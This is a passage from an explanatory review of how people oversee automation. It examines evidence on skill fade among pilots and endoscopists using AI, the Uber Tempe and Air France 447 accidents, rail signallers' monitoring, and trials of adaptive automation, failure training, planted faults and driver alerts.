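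The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During the arrival, their errors did not differ significantly between flying with the autopilot and flying without it. They flew the approach to landing only by hand, and it made no significant difference whether they had the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, again by hand. Without the flight director, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds, compared with 6% when they had it. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text reverses the two conditions.)

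The pilots did worse at navigation. In this part of the test, they had to use radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight computer they normally relied on, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map.

| Navigation task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Follow the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
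| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that normally warns of such failures. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong, but often did not investigate. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 commented on it, 11 checked it against another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots followed the false reading until a stall warning went off, and 8 of them triggered it four or more times. The equivalent in a warehouse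 would be a worker who sees that a robot arm's camera is misreading labels but keeps packing from its screen.

Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-flying skills last well if pilots have learned them thoroughly, while thinking skills fade. But they tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill any of them had lost. Some of these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing a faulty instrument. Three of the 16 did not report much practice at it in their original training.

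Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep up their hand-flying, although only two flew without the flight director as well. None practised navigating by radio beacon. The gap between hand-flying and navigation could therefore partly reflect this difference in practice rather than how durable each skill is. The 1971 study does not have this problem, because its pilots practised neither skill.

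Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with 16 pilots, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who stop following the flight when the computer navigates may lose the habit of doing it themselves. Another possible explanation is that some people are more easily distracted and navigate worse for that reason.

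### Pilots with more and less recent practice

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that recent practice makes a difference to hand-flying skill, whereas Casner and colleagues suggest that the skill lasts well without it. They randomly selected 126 airline pilots, divided between captains and first officers and between short-haul and long-haul fleets. Each pilot flew a simulated instrument approach by hand, without the flight director, and the researchers measured how far the aircraft drifted from the ideal path.

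Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely. Fleet type best predicted a pilot's performance, and recent practice predicted it better than total flying experience or time since flight school. An earlier study of 57 Airbus pilots, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), also found that performance varied with practice and training.

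The two sets of findings conflict less than they first appear to. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter on a real flight. A pilot can become noticeably less precise without making errors that large. Casner and colleagues themselves describe the pilots' hand-flying as somewhat rusty.

The full title of *Flying the Needles* includes the claim that automation "erodes" these skills, but the comparison cannot show this. The researchers tested pilots at one moment rather than following them over time. Short-haul pilots also use autopilots but take off and land far more often, so the long-haul pilots may have been less precise because they flew fewer approaches of any kind. A test of automation itself would compare pilots who make the same number of approaches but hand-fly different shares of them.

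In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to perform five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. This comes closer to evidence of decline, since any pilot who held that certificate must once have met the standard. However, pilots are likely to do better on a licence test they have prepared for than in a study on an ordinary day, even if they have lost no skill.

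### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for polyps, small growths that include adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still moves the camera and removes the growths, so the software is not a robot, but the doctor works with it much as an inspector works with an automated checker.

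Budzyń and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), or by about 60 patients per 1,000.

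A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the fall. The patients may have changed, detection may already have been falling, or it may vary with the season. Doctors might also have reserved the software for the patients they thought most likely to have polyps, which would lower the detection rate in the rest. The researchers still found lower detection after AI was introduced when they adjusted for some differences between the procedures, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

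The result is also less precise than the number of patients suggests. The reported margin of error runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a fall of 10.5, which is the range that results from treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent. But only 19 doctors performed them, and if a few did worse during those three months, their patients' results would have shifted together. Allowing for this might give a wider range.

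Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed how they searched rather than lost any skill. They went on doing colonoscopies throughout the three months, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on. A doctor who got used to waiting for the software's box might search less thoroughly on days without it. Her patients would be no better off than if she had lost skill, but she might recover in a week, whereas a lost skill could take months to rebuild.

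### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen and colleagues tested whether any effect of using AI software lasts after doctors lose access to it. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

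| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers removed it, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep a gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, but it almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors in this group who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of its 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often at the end than at the start, and three found them more often.

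This study measured the same doctors over time, but it could have missed a moderate loss. Among the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for an average of about two years by the last phase. They would normally have improved over that time, which could have hidden some harm from the software.

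Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Another difference is that the Polish figures cover adenomas of any size and the Norwegian figures only larger polyps, so doctors who had begun to overlook very small growths would look worse in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

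In another 2026 follow-up, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years in which doctors also used the software. Pedersen and colleagues caution that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

A trial could settle much of this by randomly giving the software to half of a large group of doctors for six months, then testing everyone without it. Seasonal changes would affect both halves equally. Testing the doctors again a month later would distinguish a lapse in searching from a more lasting loss of skill.

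### Beginners who learn with the machine

The doctors in these studies had all learned to find polyps before they used AI. People who start out with a machine may never build the skill. Mitchell and colleagues raise this risk for users of AI agents but offer no new measurements.

Some evidence from colonoscopy points in the opposite direction. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) examined six doctors' later independent work and found that those who trained with AI did better than those who trained conventionally. Beginners may learn what to look for by seeing boxes drawn around polyps. But with only six doctors, one unusually talented trainee could account for the difference. The study also compared two groups, so it can't show how any individual's skill changed.

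Results may depend on how much the learner still has to do. The polyp software leaves the doctor to handle the camera, judge each area it marks and remove the growth, while a new warehouse worker who watches an arm pack boxes gets no practice at packing. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which the effect of AI help on how well people learned a set of programming tools depended on how they used the help.

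### Surgical trainees and robots

Surgery is the clearest case of robots reducing how much practice beginners get. Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology, described it in *Shadow Learning* (2019). He spent two years observing robotic and open surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading US teaching hospitals about how trainees learn.

In open surgery, an experienced surgeon usually needs help, so a trainee assists from the start and gradually takes on more of the operation. In robotic surgery, the surgeon at the console can control the instruments alone. Beane found that this greatly limited how much trainees did, and that only a minority became competent.

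Those who succeeded mostly used methods that were not approved. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed outside real operations, and took opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

The robot in these operations has a low degree of automation, because the surgeon directs every movement. Trainees lost practice because the robot let one person do work that had required two. An assisting arm in a warehouse could have the same effect if it let one experienced packer lift goods that once took two workers. A new packer would then have nobody to work beside and learn from, even though the arm made no decisions.

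Beane's fieldwork shows how trainees came to miss out on practice, which test scores alone would not reveal. He observed what trainees did and how they learned, but did not measure whether any skill declined. His findings also concern competence with the robot itself. They do not establish whether surgeons who trained mainly on robots can operate by hand if the robot fails or a patient starts bleeding heavily, which also matters for oversight.

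Direct measurements of open-surgery skill in such surgeons are hard to find. The nearest evidence Tatel describes concerns trainee surgeons who returned from a period of research. The trainees and their supervisors felt that the trainees' technical skills had slipped, but these were opinions, and the trainees had been away from surgery altogether rather than working with robots.

A useful study would recruit newly qualified surgeons who had done similar numbers of operations, some mostly with robots and some mostly by hand. At the start and every year after, each would perform the same open procedure on a realistic model, and assessors who did not know how the surgeons had trained would score the results. If the robot-trained surgeons did worse on the first test, they had probably never acquired the skill. If both groups began equal and those who then worked mainly with robots fell behind,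 their skill had faded.

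## Accident investigations and observation of workplaces

Accident investigators can reconstruct how reliance combined with other causes in real work, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Their reports describe an operator in Arizona who had stopped watching the road, and an airline crew who took control at once but misunderstood what was wrong. These reports seldom show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes, because a mistake corrected in time usually causes no accident to investigate. Researchers can learn some of this by observing ordinary shifts.

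### What the car detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was designed to drive a mapped route by itself. Because the system was still in development, an operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) uses the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

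| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
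| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

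Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to handle a real emergency, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely, and by then it was too late. The alarm therefore sounded 5.4 seconds after the radar first detected the woman, which left the operator a fifth of a second to respond.

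The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and reported that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

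### What the operator was doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Cabin video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap of the same stretch of road where the crash happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about five seconds later. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

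About 19 minutes earlier, the car had alerted her that its automation was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm while the show was playing. In the crash, however, she needed to notice a danger that the software had not recognised.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. Takeovers in the driving experiments took an average of 2.7 seconds, so even an attentive operator might not have stopped in time. But if the operator had started braking 2.7 seconds after the car left the curve before the crash site, and had braked as hard as the car allowed, it would have been travelling at about 15 mph when it reached the woman, and she would have had slightly longer to get out of the way.

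The board called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She certainly checked the car less often than its risk of failure warranted, but it is harder to establish that the car's reliability was the reason. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which could have made her overconfident, but a bored or careless operator might have watched television even on the first day.

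The board also stated that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. That claim is too broad, because participants in the early laboratory experiments monitored well when they had no other task. But those sessions were short, and the Tempe operator had given herself another task by watching the show.

### How the company supervised its operators

The board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed the woman's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

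Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then gave the recording task to the driver, on a simpler tablet. The company said the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she had no colleague beside her who might notice a hazard or object if she watched a television show.

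Nobody can tell whether a second operator would have prevented this crash. The second operator's main job was to use the laptop, and people sometimes put less effort into checking when they share the work. But a second operator would probably have noticed the first looking at a phone for a third of the journey.

Uber had also installed a camera facing the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the video. The company kept no count of its checks and said it usually made them after a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number of offenders could have been much higher, because the company mostly reviewed video after somebody had complained.

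Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. If her earlier trips were similar, a supervisor could have discovered the problem by watching a few minutes of video chosen at random.

### Air France flight 447

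Unlike the operator in Tempe, who noticed the danger too late, the pilots of Air France flight 447 knew immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, describes the sequence of events.

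The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the failure. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings became inconsistent. One of the two co-pilots said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to keep it flying. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot kept pulling it up for much of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

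The speed reading on the left side of the cockpit was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the crew never connected the loss of the readings with the correct procedure, and BEA concluded that they did not diagnose the stall. The warnings may have made diagnosis harder. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

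All three pilots had practised dealing with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. It is unclear from the crash whether they had lost the skill through years of using an autopilot, had never learned it well enough, or could not apply it amid confusing signals. The crash does show that a very fast takeover can still fail. The 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had similar trouble with false speed readings in a simulator.

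### What a collection of accidents can and cannot show

A larger set of cases makes it easier to see how varied the causes are. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013 that involved problems between crews and aircraft systems. The brief descriptions mention complacency or over-reliance in only one case, a DC-10 accident in New York in 1984, and possible overconfidence in another. Other cases involved quite different problems:

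- Near Miami in 1972, a crew became absorbed in an apparent fault with the landing gear. A light push on the controls had switched off the function that held the aircraft's altitude, and nobody heard the warning.
- On a flight in 1985, an autopilot compensated for an engine that had lost power until it reached the limits of its control. This hid the approaching loss of control from the crew, who recovered only after a steep dive.
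- In Warsaw in 1993, an aircraft's software did not register that it had landed, which delayed the systems that slow it down. It ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

Accidents often had several causes. In the 2013 Asiana crash in San Francisco, the pilot unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control and the crew did not monitor their speed adequately. US investigators also blamed poor documentation, inadequate training and probable fatigue. Telling the pilots to trust the automation less would have addressed only some of these causes.

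The same mistake can have very different outcomes. In San Diego in 1990, a pilot set a descent of 3,000 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.0 degrees. Somebody caught the error, but only after the aircraft had descended too low. In Strasbourg in 1992, a crew apparently set 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed. Investigators who studied only fatal crashes would miss the San Diego error.

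This selection makes it easy to misread how often a factor appears in accident reports. Suppose robot arms fail 1,000 times, and the operator is distracted during 100 of those failures. If attentive operators catch 98% of failures and distracted ones catch half, there will be 18 accidents with an attentive operator and 50 with a distracted one, so distraction will appear in 74% of accidents. But it would also appear in 74% if operators were distracted 74% of the time and performed just as well when distracted. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need to know how often operators were distracted when nothing went wrong.

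Reports of near misses help, and Gawron draws on a confidential system through which US crews can submit them voluntarily. But people can't report errors they didn't notice. A US Federal Aviation Administration team found that 28% of the reports it examined involved incorrect settings, while only 6% involved pilots' confusion about the automation's current mode. The team suggested that the second figure might be low because pilots don't always notice this confusion.

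Companies could record successful interventions more systematically. Uber's records include 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. In another, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, so taking over can also cause harm. Uber had instructed operators to mark on the tablet, when possible, whether they took over in response to a hazard. Counting the takeovers made in response to hazards, and reviewing video of what the operators were doing beforehand, would show how often human oversight worked as well as how often it failed.

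### Rail signallers at work

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports a researcher's observations of 21 railway signallers overseeing automation on ordinary working days. The signallers worked at four UK control centres, and all had at least five years' experience with Automatic Route Setting (called Automated Route Setting in the paper). This system uses the timetable to set each train's route and determines which late train should go first. The signallers monitor it and can set a route themselves before the system does.

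The researcher sat with the signallers for 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading. They spent the rest mainly on planning and communication. Individual signallers spent between 16% and 73% of a session monitoring.

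Interventions usually lasted about eight seconds, so intervening 9% of the time amounts to roughly one intervention every minute and a half. These signallers got far more practice than the Tempe operator, who took control only once in the 20 minutes before the crash. They also never left their workstations for as long as three minutes. They spent more time watching while sitting back than while sitting up, but they frequently intervened after sitting back, so they must have been taking in at least some of what they saw.

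After each session, the signallers rated the system on 19 statements. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most, judging each signaller against others at the same workstation. Those who intervened less were more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, and they reported more trust in it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in real workplaces that use safety-critical automation.

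The evidence for that ranking is thin. One statement about reliability separated the groups almost as much as the statements about understanding did. Because every signaller used the same system, the study could not show what would happen if the system became less reliable. The researchers also made at least 57 comparisons, of which about three would be statistically significant by chance even if the groups did not differ. They found nine significant differences, which suggests that some were real but does not show which ones.

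It is also unclear whether signallers intervene less because they understand the system and can predict that it will choose correctly, or feel that they understand it because they seldom intervene and so rarely test their expectations. The researchers did not test the signallers' knowledge or measure whether their interventions reduced delays, so the study cannot show which group oversaw the trains better. A follow-up study could occasionally pause the display, ask signallers which route the system will set next, and compare their answers with what it does.

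### Remote help for robotaxis and warehouse robots

The signallers chose when to step in, but a remote worker who assists driverless taxis often waits for a request from the software, as does the worker who helps the unattended warehouse arm. A taxi's software might send a request when it cannot determine how to pass a blocked lane. The worker looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, while the software still drives the car.

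The Tempe crash shows the weakness of relying on a car's software to detect most problems itself. The software repeatedly reclassified the woman but did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. A remote worker asked for help at that point could not have understood the scene in time. Remote help suits a car that has stopped safely and cannot determine how to continue, but it offers little protection when a car is making an error that its software has not detected.

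Somebody else may notice such an error, for example a passenger, another driver or a customer who receives the wrong bottle. A company can also assign staff to watch machines that have not sent a request for help, but each person can watch only a few closely.

The number of machines per worker is hard to interpret by itself. As with the robot arms in the fan-out calculations, waits can be very long even when the average workload is light, for example if a power cut disables the traffic lights and many taxis need help at once.

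A company's own figures on requests for help need similar care. If its taxis request help half as often as they did a year ago, the software may have improved, or engineers may have changed it to request help only at a higher level of uncertainty. In the second case, the cars could be making more mistakes that no worker sees. To distinguish these explanations, the company would need to report how quickly workers responded and how many errors people noticed before the software detected them.

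## Trials of ways to keep people able to intervene

Doing a machine's job by hand for ten minutes, or seeing it fail once early on, can help people catch its later failures. The laboratory trials that found this followed people for a few hours at most, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts through years of work. In cars, alerts get most drivers to respond within seconds, but some drivers learn to respond without watching the road. Robots that can stop safely on their own need less rescuing by people, but someone still has to find out why they stopped.

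### Handing work back or taking it away

Adaptive automation adjusts how much a machine does as conditions change. It can take some work from an overloaded operator, or hand work back to one who has become too detached from it. The adjustment might follow an event such as a rush order, a drop in the operator's performance, or a physical sign of strain such as a change in heart rate. A warehouse system could take over Ben's labelling when orders pile up, or give him ten boxes to pack by hand after he misses a wrong item.

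Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested briefly handing an automated task back to people. The tasks were much like those in the early monitoring experiments, with automation monitoring the engine during three 30-minute sessions. Every group caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes with it. Some participants then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again, and they caught significantly more of its failures afterward. This worked whether everyone in a group got the ten minutes or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

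The ten minutes may have reminded people to look at the engine display, or taught them what a fault looks like. They may also have helped just by breaking the monotony, since breaks helped Mackworth's participants too. Adding a group that spent ten minutes on an unrelated task would help separate these explanations. In a warehouse, the main drawback would be lost output. If an arm makes 300 picks an hour and a worker makes 100, working by hand for ten minutes in every 90 would reduce output by about 33 of 450 picks, or 7%.

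Having software take over some of people's work also improved their oversight in a trial with simulated robots. In Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, 16 people ran five-minute missions with a robot aircraft and a robot ground vehicle. They identified targets, redirected the ground vehicle when it stopped, answered radio calls and reported when icons moved on a map. In some missions, software took over identifying the targets at the halfway point, either every time (the "fixed" version) or only if the person had noticed too few of the icon movements (the "adaptive" version).

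| Measure | No automation | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload that participants reported (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The gains over no automation are large and fit the earlier finding that people monitor better when a machine relieves them of a competing task. The adaptive version's apparent advantage is harder to explain. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the software took over at the same halfway point as in the fixed version, so nearly everyone got the same help at the same time. Tailoring the help to the person can therefore hardly explain a 15-point difference in the map changes they noticed. The trial also didn't measure whether people would notice the target software's own mistakes.

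Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found that it improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures, such as responses to failures, by about 0.30. On the safety-related measures, the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it. Some of the studies compared adaptive automation with manual work rather than fixed automation, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all.

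Adaptive automation can also create new problems. Johnson reports that the benefits were smallest and least consistent when a drop in the operator's performance triggered the change, and that some operators found this stressful. An operator may be unsure whether she or the machine is in control, or expect the machine to deal with an emergency that she is supposed to handle. Showing operators when and why the machine's role has changed could help, as could letting them overrule the change. Letting operators choose when to take work back avoids some of the confusion, but a complacent operator may see no reason to take any back.

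### Letting people experience failures

Trainers can tell operators that a machine will sometimes fail, or also let them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared these approaches using the simulated life-support system described earlier. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed.

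The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. When it first failed to raise an alarm, 80% of those who had received only a warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. These are about eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Students who had experienced failures also looked at about a third more information while the system appeared to be working normally.

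When the aid missed a second alarm, the two groups did about equally well, and 22% and 18% overlooked the fault. One failure during the work had apparently taught the first group much of what the second had learned in training. Such training is therefore most valuable where the first failure could be disastrous. A warehouse that packs shampoo could let its workers learn from a robot arm's first mistake, but a hospital could not reasonably do that with a surgical robot.

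The training's effect was also quite specific to the kind of failure it included. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, about three-quarters of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more carefully, but did not look more often for faults it had failed to report. Workers who have seen an arm pack the wrong bottle may likewise be no better prepared for an arm that fails to report a jam. Trainers would need to include each important kind of failure, which is difficult when a robot can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

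*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results here are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing failures substantially reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it, and did not reduce another. Most students who received only a warning were unprepared.

### Scheduled practice by hand

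Manual practice is meant to preserve the skills an operator needs after noticing a failure. The ten-minute exercise in the flight simulation improved monitoring, but that trial did not test whether practice preserves skills over months. Johnson found no study of adaptive automation that measured long-term skill retention. Two studies tested manual performance soon afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

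Employers therefore have to base a practice schedule on what researchers know about forgetting. The 2025 meta-analysis of movement skills estimated that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice. If the loss follows a steady exponential curve and each practice session restores the skill fully, a worker would lose about 10% of her gains between monthly sessions, 47% between six-monthly sessions and 72% between annual ones. These estimates are rough, because an experienced picker may forget more slowly and one session may not restore everything. An hour of practice a month would take less than 1% of a full-time worker's hours.

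What people practise matters as much as how often. Most of the 747 pilots kept up their hand-flying, but none practised the radio navigation that gave them more trouble. A warehouse that scheduled an hour of ordinary packing each month might also preserve the wrong skill. When the arm fails, the worker may have to judge why it stopped, remove a jammed item and follow the correct sequence to restart it. Practice should cover these tasks, preferably starting from a half-finished order, since that is what she would take over.

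An employer could test practice schedules by randomly assigning experienced workers to practise monthly, every six months or not at all, then asking all of them to recover from the same staged failure after a year. How quickly and correctly they recovered would show whether the extra sessions were worth their cost.

### Planting faults during work

Real weapons are rare in passengers' bags, so airports use planted faults. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. These tests give screeners a reason to keep looking and feedback on their mistakes, and they provide a record of how many test images each screener catches. A warehouse could similarly make a robot arm pack the wrong bottle occasionally.

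Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* comes close to testing this idea for automation. In its laboratory experiment, 88 engineering students worked with the life-support system. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44.

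The benefit seemed to last through the longer sessions, which took about two hours. In those sessions, students who had experienced the early failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. They did not take significantly longer to do so, but their trust in the aid took a long time to recover. However, the main result would no longer have been statistically significant if one more student in the early-failure group had followed the wrong advice.

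Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it, so more checking would not have prevented every mistake either. Planted faults could at least reveal this problem, because they test whether a worker catches an error, not just whether she looks.

Planted errors also give an employer far more data than real failures do. An arm that makes 1,000 picks a day and errs once in 10,000 would make only about two errors in 20 working days. If the warehouse planted two wrong bottles a day, it would have 40 tests in the same period. If the worker caught 30% of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that she was missing a large share.

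But she would also miss 28 planted errors that month, compared with one or two real ones. The warehouse would have to track every planted bottle and hold back its box, or the test would cause more harm than the arm's own mistakes. Planted bottles would also have to resemble those mistakes, since a worker might learn to spot the tests and still miss the real errors. For a fast vehicle or an arm carrying a heavy load, a deliberate error could injure someone, so those tests should be run in a simulator.

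### Alerts and lockouts in cars

Carmakers try to detect inattention before a failure. The car checks for signs of attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road, and gives increasingly insistent alerts if it doesn't find them. Some cars also lock the driver out of the automation for a time.

The month-long Tesla trial described earlier, reported in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), gives the most detailed picture of how drivers adapt. The car inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If it detected too little force, it displayed a message and a flashing light, then added tones, and finally slowed down and switched off automated steering for the rest of the drive. Across the 14 drivers, the car issued an alert about every three miles.

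| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Escalations became rarer, but the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel around first-stage alerts rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks. The share of time they looked away from both the road and the display rose by nine points. Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both weeks. After the alert ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner in the last week than in the first.

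The alerts also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because the message appeared on a screen in the centre of the car. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. This is a significant drawback for an alert meant to restore attention to the road, although it lasted only about three seconds on average.

The fall in lockouts is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because one driver had 12 of the 16. The trial also had no group that drove without alerts, so it cannot show whether drivers would have paid even less attention without them. IIHS concludes that escalating alerts change drivers' behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed for that change to result in attentive driving.

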